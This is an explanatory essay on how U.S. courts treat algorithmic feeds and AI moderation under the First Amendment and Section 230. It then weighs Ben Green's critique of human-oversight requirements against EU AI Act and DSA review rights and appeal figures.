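In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court considered laws in Texas and Florida that limited how large platforms could moderate and rank posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined the laws' full range of applications. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, said that a platform engages in expression when it compiles a feed according to its own content standards. The majority did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

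Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined that opinion and wrote separately about automation. If people decide to remove posts that support a candidate, and write software to find them, the First Amendment protects that choice even if the software does nearly all the deleting. But Barrett asked whether any human being has made an expressive choice if the owners tell an AI system to remove "hateful" posts and leave it to decide what is hateful. On this view, protection depends less on whether a person reviews each post than on whether people chose the standard, so one human decision about a rule could protect millions of automated removals.

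Eight weeks later the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied *Moody* against a platform in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). A mother had sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok's algorithm had recommended. The court reasoned that if a platform's ranking is its own expression, the recommendation was TikTok's speech and not merely information from another person, so Section 230 did not bar the claims about it. The court suggested that the answer might have been different if the girl had searched for the video. The ruling treats an automated recommendation as the company's own act, even though no employee picked the video for her.

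Courts that ruled in 2025 did not settle the matter:

- In *M.P. v. Meta* the Fourth Circuit held that arranging other people's posts is what a publisher does, so Section 230 barred a claim that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalize the gunman in the 2015 Charleston church shooting.
- In *Patterson v. Meta* a New York appeals court dismissed claims over the 2022 Buffalo supermarket shooting by three votes to two. It held that Section 230 protected the platforms, and that the First Amendment would protect them if the rankings were their own speech.
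- In *NetChoice v. Bonta* the Ninth Circuit left in place most of a California law restricting personalized feeds for children. It said that whether a feed is expressive depends on how it works, which a trade association could not establish for all its members at once.

A federal judge in Florida faced a question similar to Barrett's that year, in a lawsuit over a teenager's death. At an early stage of the case, the judge declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

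These rulings give platforms a reason to describe the same ranking differently depending on the case. A company fighting a state law benefits from stressing the human judgment in its feed, while one facing a lawsuit in the Third Circuit benefits from calling the feed a neutral tool that passes on other people's posts. Overriding the ranking of individual items makes the neutral-tool description harder to defend. If an employee had pinned the blackout video, the choice would have been even more plainly TikTok's own, though the Fourth Circuit might still treat pinning as ordinary publishing.

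### Whether a required human helps

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. He cites evidence that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, because they defer to bad advice and override good advice. Requiring oversight therefore removes little of the danger, but it reassures the public and lets an agency adopt a tool that it could not otherwise defend. When the tool causes harm, the agency and its supplier can blame the caseworker who had the power to stop it, making that person a "moral crumple zone".

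Green would make institutions responsible instead. According to *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the proposal would require an agency to justify using the system and evaluate it, and would give the public a democratic say in approving it. Green's own proposal would also require the agency to produce evidence that its form of oversight works before relying on it.

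The first step of Green's argument, that human oversight does not work, is better supported in some settings than in others. Bail judges mostly made things worse, but hotline screeners in Allegheny County noticed many scores that were too low, and Danish recruiters reduced a gender imbalance. These results also support Green's demand for evidence, since nobody could have known which groups would do well without measuring them. The AI Act partly answers the second step, because adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk category. It does less about blame, because an employer can claim to have given the overseer the authority and support that Article 26 requires.

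Defenders of a right to human review can reply that Green's evidence is mainly about overseers, who watch a stream of cases and have to guess which ones are wrong. A reviewer who handles a complaint hears from a person who says why a particular decision is wrong and may know something the software does not. Overrides seem to help most in that situation. The right also matters apart from accuracy, because it gives people someone to question. Article 20 requires a reasoned decision on each complaint, and a separate article of the AI Act entitles people to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affects them.

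The DSA's results give this reply some support. In the law's first two years, users made 165 million internal appeals and won about 50 million of them, or 30 per cent, according to Commission figures in Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights* (2026). eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that out-of-court bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the disputes they resolved.

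If the reversals were right, platforms corrected a great many mistakes, but the figures can't show whether they were right or how much of the reviewing people did. Users also appeal few decisions. At the database's current pace, platforms would make about 15 billion decisions in two years, so 165 million appeals would be about one per cent of them. If platforms fix mistakes only when someone complains, the rest stay uncorrected.

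The law could combine Green's proposal with a right to review. It could require an agency to prove that its tool and its oversight work before using them, and still let people the agency refuses ask an official to review the decision. But that official can usually reverse only the individual refusal, not the threshold that caused it, so people with the same complaint may each have to win their own review.
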